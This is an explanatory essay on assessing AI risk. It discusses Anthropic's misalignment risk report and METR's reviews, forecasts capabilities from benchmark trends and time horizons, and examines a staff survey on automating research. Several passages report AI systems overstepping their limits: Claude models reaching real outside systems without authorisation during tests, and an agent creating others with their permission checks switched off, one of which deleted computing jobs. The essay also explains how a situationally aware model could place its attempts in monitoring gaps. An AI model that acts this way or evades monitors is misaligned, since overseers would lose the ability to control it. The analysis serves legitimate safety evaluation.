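| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low expected harm overall, with no separate chance | (same judgement) | Likely |

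thezvi describes these divisions as accounting identities. They are true by definition, but they help only if someone can estimate the terms. He also doubts the last entry for pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists and nobody knows about it, detection has already failed, and safeguards that depend on detection will probably fail too. This is the same dependence that makes multiplying steps misleading. The third factor has to assume that the first has come true, and in that case the safeguards look weaker than they do today. Several claims also rest on a shared assumption, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", so one mistake there would raise several terms at once.

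Some parts of the argument are specific enough to test. For most reversible harms inside the company, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, that some attempts would fall where monitors operate, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then stop the harm. If monitors examine a random fraction m of activity, the chance that they look at one or more of n attempts is

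1 − (1 − m)^n.

For certain actions by common coding agents, the monitors sample 25% of the traffic. At that rate, 20 attempts would give a 99.7% chance that a monitor examined at least one. For other internal traffic that involves tools, the rate is 0.2%, and the chance falls to about 4%. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the cyber incidents behind the report's change of rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. These figures assume that a model does not know where the monitors are. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough awareness of its situation could, in principle, predict some of the gaps in monitoring. If a model made every attempt inside a gap, repeated attempts would not increase the chance that a monitor examined one.

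### Are eight pathways enough?

Claim 7 has to support more than the others because it concerns harms that nobody has described. thezvi finds the list useful but rejects the claim. In his view, success against the eight listed dangers would be good evidence about unlisted ones only if the eight were a "held out test set". The term comes from machine learning, where researchers keep some examples out of training and use them to check whether a model has learned something general. Anthropic knew the eight pathways when it designed its safeguards, so good protection against them may indicate little about a danger it didn't anticipate.

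A defender of Claim 7 could reply that the pathways describe the main things of value that a model inside an AI company could damage or take over, such as research, code, training data and its own parameters, and were never meant to be a random sample. On this view, an unexpected plan would still have to target one of these, and the safeguards don't depend on knowing the plan. For example, Anthropic's monitors look for deception of users, sabotage of tasks and attempts to reduce oversight, as well as for the eight pathways. This is a good answer for new ways of reaching a listed target, but it is much weaker for unlisted targets and for safeguards that fail for a reason nobody anticipated.

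Events in 2026 allow a rough check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access for a test. According to ai.rud.is, AISI ran one challenge 122 times in late July, and in ten of them a model acted against real targets without permission.

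None of the eight pathways is an attack on an ordinary outside organisation during a test. The closest is autonomous operation, but these models had not copied themselves out of anyone's control. The August report has no chapter on offensive cyber activity, even though Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that cybersecurity incidents led the company to raise its rating of this risk. These incidents do not refute Claim 7, because it is about catastrophes and none of them was one. But they show that models can cause real harm by a route that the list doesn't clearly include.

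The way the incidents were discovered is also evidence against relying on general safeguards. As thezvi points out, Anthropic had not noticed the unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. That review covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is reassuring about that kind of incident, but Anthropic was looking for signs of internet access, so it could find only more examples of a problem it already knew about.

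The definition of misalignment covers computation that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the document that sets out how Claude should behave. It leaves out other harms, including those caused by honest mistakes. The August report describes an agent that created several others with their permission checks switched off, one of which deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent that deleted them meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. thezvi argues that a focus on intended harm misses cases like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says most of the damage was incidental and included corruption of the training process, which could undermine safety research as thoroughly as deliberate sabotage.

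Outsiders have checked the argument only lightly. The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarises the result as questioning the method while agreeing that the risk is low. Reviewers who work only from a company's own account can find faults in its reasoning, but they cannot search incident logs for a pathway the company missed.

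Anthropic could make Claim 7 easier to test by asking an outside group to list pathways without seeing Anthropic's eight. If the outsiders listed ten and six matched Anthropic's, a standard formula would estimate the total as 8 × 10 / 6, or about 13. Four of those would be new to Anthropic, and one or two would be missing from both lists. Software engineers use this method to estimate how many faults a code inspection has missed. It assumes the two groups think independently. People who have read the same papers tend to think of the same dangers and miss the same ones, so the true total would probably be higher than the estimate.

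An easier improvement is to collect events that nobody can explain. thezvi suggests that monitors should flag anything they do not understand, even if it matches no known form of misbehaviour. If unexplained cases kept accumulating, they would be evidence against the claim that the list is sufficient, and the team could use them to build the next pathway.

### The dispute over hypothetical reasoning

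Critics of scenario reasoning argue that a vivid story can persuade people more than the evidence justifies. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a 1982 experiment that showed this effect in professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher figure, although a suspension preceded by an invasion cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason. The invasion made the story easier to believe by supplying a cause. Detail can make an AI scenario seem too likely in the same way, while multiplying the probabilities of its steps as if they were independent can make it seem too unlikely.

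In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar scepticism to AI. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss, because it is uncertain whether the risk is above zero. They also object to particular steps in harm scenarios, such as the familiar thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips takes the order too literally and seizes the world's resources. They reply that an organisation would try a system on less important work before giving it that much power, and a system with so little common sense would fail there. They prefer policies that would make society more resilient whichever forecast is right.

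This criticism is useful because it disputes a specific step that people can investigate. But it assumes that organisations will test systems carefully and that early tests will reveal the problem. Companies do not always test a model before giving it access, and a model may behave differently once it has more power or when it recognises a test.

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AISI (2025), compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Some researchers then believed that apes were forming sentences, but later analysis of one chimpanzee, Nim, suggested that he was largely copying his trainers' signs. The paper criticises the AI research for similar faults, including reliance on anecdotes, readiness to attribute human traits to models, and weak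 theory. It recommends clear hypotheses and proper control conditions, and does not deny that scheming could be a real risk.

A harm scenario may be hard to refute. Suppose a team believes that a model can deceive its developers. The team will count deception in a test as support, but if the model behaves honestly, the team can say that it recognised the test and hid its ability, so neither result counts against the belief. The fifth stage of the procedure guards against this only if the team decides in advance how it will check for concealment and which result would change its mind.

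Defenders of hypothetical reasoning reply that for some harms the first clear evidence would be the harm itself. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this an "evidence dilemma", because governments may impose unnecessary measures if they act early and may act too late if they wait for strong evidence. A new biological weapon might be used without any smaller incidents beforehand to serve as a warning. Attacks on computer networks more often follow such incidents, like the unauthorised intrusions of 2026. The case for relying on scenarios is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, where a team can compare its scenarios with a growing number of real events.

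Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much a scenario can justify. When the potential catastrophe is large enough, even a small probability can seem to justify acting. A $1 precaution that would prevent a $1 million loss is worth taking at any probability above one in a million. Critics object that nobody can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk by thinking about it, so the calculation could justify almost anything. This is a serious objection to burdensome restrictions based on a scenario alone, but a much weaker one to a test that takes a few weeks and could show that the scenario is wrong.

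In a joint 2025 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Narayanan, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* writers supported more transparency, auditing and reporting by AI companies, although they still disagreed about how soon AI would transform the world.

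## Predicting untested capabilities from measured ones

A safety team can use a threat model to work out which capability matters, but it may be unable to test that capability, sometimes because the AI model does not exist yet. The team can then try to predict the result from what it has measured. Newer models usually outperform older ones, and models that do well at one kind of task usually do well at others, so a team that knows a model's scores on twenty tests has some idea of its score on another.

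### From a trend to an untested task

The prediction has three steps.

1. Combine the results of many tests into one number, a general measure of ability.
2. Work out how fast this number grows with time, or with the computing effort that goes into training, and extend the growth to the model of interest.
3. Use a curve to convert the predicted ability into a chance of success at the task in question.

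For the second step, forecasters usually assume a straight line:

A(T) = A₀ + gT

Here A₀ is the ability of the best model today, g is the yearly gain and T is the number of years. If the forecast starts from computing effort instead of time, T becomes the logarithm of the amount of computation, so that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. The curve in the third step is the logistic one from educational testing, with A for the model's ability, m for the difficulty of the task and k for the steepness:

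P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − m)))

Suppose, for illustration, that the best model scores 150 on a measure of ability, that the best score rises by 15 points a year, and that for some task m is 165 and k is 0.2. The best model's chance of success at the task is then about 5% today, 50% in a year and 95% in two years, even though ability grows at a constant rate.

The third step is the hardest, because a team can fit the curve well only if some models already succeed at the task sometimes. If m were 175 instead of 165, today's chance of success would be 0.7% instead of 5%. All of 20 attempts would fail 87% of the time if m were 175 and 38% of the time if it were 165, so a team that saw 20 failures couldn't be sure which value was right. But the date at which models reach 50% would differ by eight months. For a capability that nobody has tested, there are no results to fit, so the team has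 to take m and k from a similar task.

### General measures of ability

This kind of prediction grew out of scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's size, training data and training computation to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. Loss falls smoothly as developers add computation, so they can train several small models and predict the loss of a large one. But a threat model requires a prediction about a task, such as writing an attack program, and outsiders can rarely afford to train a series of models.

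Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training new models by using about 100 public ones. They found that a few underlying abilities could account for the models' scores on many benchmarks. Model families differed in how efficiently they turned computation into those abilities, but the same abilities led to the same scores in every family. They used this method to predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) from simpler tests that involved no tools.

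The most important of these underlying abilities is the "first principal component", the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most across the models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) reports that it accounts for around 80% of the variation in scores. The other 20% includes everything a model does unusually well or badly for its general level.

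Capability indices apply the same idea to current models. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. According to the Russian technology site ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI keeps an internal version of the index, and its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

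Anthropic also has an internal version, which METR studied for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Luisa Rodriguez describes the work in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI). METR had 11 weeks of access to the company's data, including scores for three internal models stronger than any public one. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

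This estimate depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at the model Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out. An outsider with only the public scores could therefore use too low a value of g. Outsiders also can't properly check the higher value, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

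Predictions also depend on what caused the acceleration. Rodriguez reports that METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, which could continue or grow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. If Imas and Garicano are right, progress should slow when spending does.

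### A worked example: time horizons

A general index has arbitrary units, so a score of 160 doesn't by itself indicate what a model can do. METR's measure, the time horizon, is easier to interpret. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people attempted most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

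P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × log₂(H / t)))

where t is the human time for the task, H is the model's 50% horizon and k sets how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. Human time takes the place of difficulty. This is what makes the method attractive for untested capabilities, since anyone who can estimate how long a task would take a person can read off a prediction for a model that has never tried it.

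On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The ratio between these is 10.7, or 3.42 doublings. On a logistic curve, going from 50% to 80% changes the exponent by ln 4, or 1.386, so k is 1.386 / 3.42 = 0.405. A 16-hour task is 1.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, which gives a predicted success rate of

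1 / (1 + e^(0.405 × 1.73)) ≈ 33%.

A 40-hour task is 3.05 doublings longer, and the prediction is about 22%.

In the earlier example of the clinic software company, an expert would need two weeks, or 80 working hours, to turn an update into an attack program. The curve predicts that Opus 4.5 would succeed with about 16% of updates, more than the one in ten that worried the company.

But this prediction depends on k staying the same for tasks much longer than those METR could measure well. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, allowing the relation between human time and difficulty to be nonlinear. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much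 easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A single slope fitted to all the tasks is probably too shallow for the long ones. If the true slope beyond 5 hours were twice as steep, the company's 16% would fall below 4%, and the prediction would no longer support the company's hypothesis.

Each prediction is also an average over many tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker would therefore gain less from retrying a single task than the formula for independent attempts implies, and would gain more from being able to choose among many targets.

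To predict a later model, forecasters add a doubling trend:

H(T) = H₀ × 2^(T / D)

where H₀ is the starting horizon and D is the time it takes to double. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, on which Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes. The table extends that figure by one year from the model's release in November 2025.

| Doubling time | Basis | Predicted 50% horizon after a year |
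|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024, new tasks | 92 hours |
| 109 days | Models since 2024, old tasks | 54 hours |
| 196.5 days | Models since 2019, new tasks | 19 hours |

All three doubling times come from real measurements, yet the longest prediction is almost five times the shortest. Even the choice between the old and new tasks changes the prediction by 38 hours. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of 33 models on the new tasks, partly because some older models were no longer available, and most of the new horizons fell within the previous margins of error. Small shifts in several horizons can therefore change the trend a lot.

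The starting value is also uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and that by October its data file listed a horizon of about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, that interval becomes 46 to 178 hours after a year.

Naam describes a rule of thumb connecting the two kinds of measure. Among the models METR tested, about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that ratio, growth of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 130 days, and OpenAI's 16.4 points a year imply one every 111 days. The rule is a useful cross-check, but the two measures are not fully independent because both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can grade.

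Forecasters also have to justify the shape of the trend. In 2025, METR compared straight-line, hyperbolic and exponential growth and found that exponential growth fit the data much better. A curve that levels off later would look the same at first, so the data can't show whether or where growth will stop.

### Beyond the 16-hour ceiling

In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its current tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on its ability. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

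Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives another reason for caution in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR has far fewer long tasks than short ones, and for many of the long ones it only has estimates of how long people would take. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but she still concluded that her January forecast had been much too low.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

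This provides a rough check on the extrapolation. GPT-6 Astra came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. Over that period, starting from 320 minutes, the 89-day trend gives about 48 hours and the 196.5-day trend gives about 14 hours. A 40-hour working week is much closer to 48 hours. But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tasks had changed again and most of their human times are estimates.

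Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations that its staff might use, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but now rates Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The update contains too few open-ended tasks to show how fast models are improving at them.

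Critics have long argued that METR's tasks are too tidy to predict performance at real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes that a computer can mark all the original tasks, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or limit resources. It also objects that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative sample. METR acknowledges most of the differences between its tasks and real work, and has found that agents do worse when people judge the whole result than under automatic checks.

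Company data now indicate how far predicted performance exceeds performance on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's curve would predict about 82% success on a three-hour task for a model with a 40-hour horizon and the same slope as Opus 4.5. Naam similarly compares horizons at 80% success. He estimates the real horizon at 16 minutes in OpenAI's work and 9 minutes in Google's, and says that horizons inferred from capability indices are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

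Part of this gap arises because METR times testers who are new to each task. An expert who knew the project might finish up to ten times faster, but allowing for the full factor of ten would still leave a gap of three to four times. A safety team can expect METR's curve to overstate success at messy work with unclear goals. The correction may be much smaller for writing an attack program, because the program either works or doesn't, and a model can check its own attempts.

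### Back-tests on later models

A back-test shows how well a prediction method would have worked in the past. Forecasters fit their formulas only to models that existed before a chosen date, then predict the results of later ones. Pimpale and colleagues back-tested six methods, using 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following.

They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. They counted errors only for frontier models, meaning those that did better than every earlier model or every model trained with less computation.

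Two of the methods predicted the benchmark score directly from release date or computing effort. The other four first predicted a general measure and then used it to predict the score. This measure was either the first principal component or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. The table gives each method's typical error in percentage points, measured as root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight.

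| General measure | Starting from computing effort | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

With a general measure, release date predicted scores better than computing effort did, probably because newer models benefit from better training methods as well as more computation. An error of 8 to 10 points is small enough to be useful, because a team that predicted 30% success could be fairly confident that the true figure was not 80%.

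The error is likely to be larger for an untested capability. Pimpale and colleagues left each benchmark out of the principal component before predicting it, but they still fitted the final curve to earlier models' scores on that benchmark. A team predicting an untested capability has no such scores. The back-test also included few frontier models, so the measured errors are uncertain.

The set-up of a test can change a model's score by more than the typical error of a forecast. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. They predicted that in January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of the problems with simple supporting software and 87% with the best available. When they made the forecast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with their simple software and 62.2% with the best public system.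 That 29-point difference is about three times the method's typical error. A predicted score is therefore of little use without a description of the set-up behind it.

Newer work fits the data better but hasn't removed these problems. Fithian compared his curves with METR's by cross-validation, which repeatedly hides part of the data and predicts it from the rest. His curves scored better under several rules that reward accurate probabilities. He recommends checking each time horizon against plots of how well the curve matches the results, especially when testers add longer tasks.

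Other researchers have found that predictions about particular tasks often fail. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined existing data on whether the loss of small models predicts the task performance of larger ones. After a suitable transformation, the results closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases. Small, seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

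Some of the remaining 61% might still be predictable with a different curve. But a forecaster has to choose the curve before seeing how the large model does, and several curves may fit the small models' results equally well.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews one promising way to make predictions more reliable, which is to base them on a model's loss instead of its size or compute. In 2025, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with the same loss had similar capabilities, even if their sizes and designs differed, as long as they were trained on the same data. But developers regularly change their training data, sometimes to strengthen a particular skill. Someone inside the company can check whether the data has changed too much to rely on a curve fitted to earlier models, but an outsider usually can't.

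### The dispute over sudden gains

If capabilities can appear without warning, trends in weaker models won't predict them. Jason Wei and colleagues made this concern prominent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. On simple arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply.

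Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If testers give credit only for a completely correct answer, the expected score is p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
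|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

When a test gives no partial credit, a skill can improve steadily while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement in GPT-3's arithmetic looked much smoother. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

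Later work supports part of each position. Ruan and colleagues showed that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth logistic curves, which the researchers could predict from weaker models. But Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain value, even when they used a continuous score. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that careful scoring reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it. Some tasks show inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse, and on others performance falls and then recovers as models grow.

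The jump in scores can matter to a safety team even if the scoring method creates it. An attack program that is 80% correct usually doesn't work, so an all-or-nothing score reflects how useful the program is to an attacker. Schaeffer and colleagues offer a way to get earlier warning. A team that records how many steps a model completed, or how close each failed attempt came, may see improvement while the final score is still zero.

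Fine-tuning can provide another early sign. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues trained weaker models on examples of a task and found that the jump in performance then appeared at a lower level of general ability. By measuring how far the jump moved with different amounts of fine-tuning, they could sometimes predict when it would occur without fine-tuning, for models trained with up to about four times the compute of their largest model. That is a fairly short range, and to use the method for a dangerous task, a team would have to train a model on that task.

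### How a smooth average can hide a jump

Even if general ability rises steadily, one skill can rise much faster. Suppose an index is a simple average of scores on 20 skills, and one score goes from 5% to 85% between two models while the others don't change. The index rises by four points, which would look like an ordinary improvement to anyone who didn't check the individual scores.

A jump in a dangerous skill may not affect the index if none of its tests covers that skill. Prandi and colleagues audited public benchmarks and found very few questions on dangerous capabilities.

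A model's ability can differ widely between skills. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. All three are ordinary parts of the company's research. METR found that horizons grew roughly exponentially in several fields besides software, but their lengths differed greatly between fields. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A software horizon of 40 hours therefore provides little information about how capable a model is in a biology laboratory, although the rate of improvement might be similar.

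The general score can also overstate a particular ability. Epoch gave six models tasks from its staff's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Progress is uneven partly because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, which is easiest to arrange where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A developer that created thousands of automatically marked exercises in finding software flaws might raise that skill far above the level the model's index score predicts. The team should therefore ask what a model practised before relying on a trend, because that information is often more useful than another year of index scores.

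A team can use the skills it has measured to estimate how often its predictions will miss. For each skill, it hides all the results on that skill, predicts them from the results on the others, and records the error. Suppose it does this for 20 skills and most predictions are off by less than 10 points, but the model scores 40 points higher than predicted on one. If the team then predicts 10% success on an untested dangerous task, it should plan for a small chance, perhaps one in 20, that the true figure is around 50%. This estimate assumes the dangerous skill resembles the 20 measured ones. The true figure may be lower than predicted if the developer removed dangerous material from the training data, or higher if it trained the model heavily on a related subject.

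## Using staff surveys and expert estimates where tests give no answer

Predicting one capability from others works only while models still fail some of the tests. Once a new model passes nearly all of them, a safety team has to rely more on the judgment of people who have used the model or know the field. Anthropic reached this point in February 2026, when it had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research.

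Anthropic worried that AI systems able to do research could speed up technical progress faster than anyone could manage the risks. Its safety policy therefore set a capability threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company who works remotely. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, completing most of such a researcher's short tasks would not meet the threshold. The model would also have to work reliably over long periods.

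Most of Anthropic's automated tests could no longer show that the model fell short. Anthropic reports that the model scored 0.613 on a set of scaled-down research projects, where the tests' designer had judged 0.6 to be equivalent to an entry-level researcher. On a task to make a piece of machine-learning code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up with experimental supporting software, more than twice its result with the standard software. Anthropic had set 300-fold as the equivalent of 40 hours of expert work. The exception was a set of 45 hard programming problems, of which the model solved 47% on average. Anthropic uses a score above 50% on those problems to mark a lower threshold, so the test results conflicted. The company decided that most of the tests no longer provided useful evidence and based its judgement mainly on a survey of its own staff.

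### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether they thought it more than 50% likely that better supporting software and tools could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic included people from general research, infrastructure and maintenance. But people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

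Eleven of the 16 answered that replacement was unlikely, three that it was likely with such improvements, and two that it was already possible. Some of the five who answered "likely" or "already possible" had given other answers that conflicted with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, took a more pessimistic view. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

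Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many positive answers would mean that a model had reached the threshold. It expected only that such a model would receive many, from most or all parts of the company. It was hard to tell whether five out of 16 met that expectation, so the conclusion depended on the follow-up conversations.

The staff's comments were more informative than the count. Several respondents thought the model had enough "raw power" for the job, and said it sometimes finished an entry-level researcher's week-long task in under a day with some human help. But they said it struggled to manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself, weigh the organisation's priorities, and revise a plan when new information arrived. A team could design a test for each of these weaknesses.

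Respondents also estimated how much the model raised their own productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% (1.3 times normal output) to 700% (eight times), with a median of 100%. Differences between their jobs may explain part of this range, but its width also suggests that some respondents could not judge the effect well.

In the system card, Anthropic called its case more tenuous than for any previous model and placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone". The summary of the Risk Report sounds more confident, describing the model as far from able to automate research in key fields. The system card's case is about one entry-level job, while the Risk Report's claim is about advancing a whole field, which takes much more ability. Good evidence that the model cannot do the job would also support the claim about the field, because a model that cannot do the job cannot advance the field alone.

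### METR's objections

METR examined this argument in March and April 2026 for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic gave METR the list of survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, neither of which is public. METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, and rated none critical.

One significant fault was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. Even if all 16 respondents had chosen it and been right, the chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher might have been anywhere from zero to just under 50%, but Anthropic was using these answers to support a rating of "very low" risk. METR suggested adding an option such as a chance below 1%, or letting people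 give any percentage.

The survey's wording may also have biased answers downwards. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the safety level at stake, and staff read in the first lines that their answers were one of the main inputs to ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR graded these faults as minor, although they would all bias answers in the same direction.

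The follow-up had a similar bias. Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk, so nobody who had wrongly answered "unlikely" had a chance to correct their answer. Suppose eight of the 16 really think replacement likely, eight think it unlikely, and one person in each group misreads the question. The first count is still eight, because the two errors cancel out. If the company contacts only those who answered "likely", it corrects only one of the errors, and the count falls to seven. This effect is small, but people may also feel pressure to give a reassuring answer when a colleague asks them to explain their answers. METR had no reason to think this pressure was strong and graded the problem as minor, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

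METR also found a mistake in the final count. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had still counted them with the rest. The accurate count was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer. METR dropped this objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

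METR considered the sample of 16 a minor weakness. If nobody in a random sample of 16 thinks replacement likely, as many as 17% of all staff could still think so, because a sample of that size would miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). The uncertainty is even wider for the original answers, where five of the 16 were positive and the 95% confidence interval for the whole staff runs from 11% to 59%.

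A larger sample would measure staff opinion more precisely, but staff may not be able to judge the matter. In the METR study mentioned earlier, programmers wrongly believed that AI tools were speeding them up. Anthropic's question was even harder, because it was about what the model could do with software that nobody had built yet. Some respondents had also used earlier versions of the model instead of the final one. METR graded this doubt as significant.

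Another significant objection to the threshold was that AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing anyone. Suppose researchers spend four-fifths of their time programming, running experiments and analysing results. If AI did all of that in negligible time, the same people could direct five times as many projects, as long as they had enough computing power. Every respondent could then truthfully answer that the model could not replace a researcher, even though progress had become several times faster.

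Despite these faults, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the original Risk Report alone. What persuaded it were its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated an important field of research. Anthropic also privately shared capability-index scores and examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but were not enough on their own.

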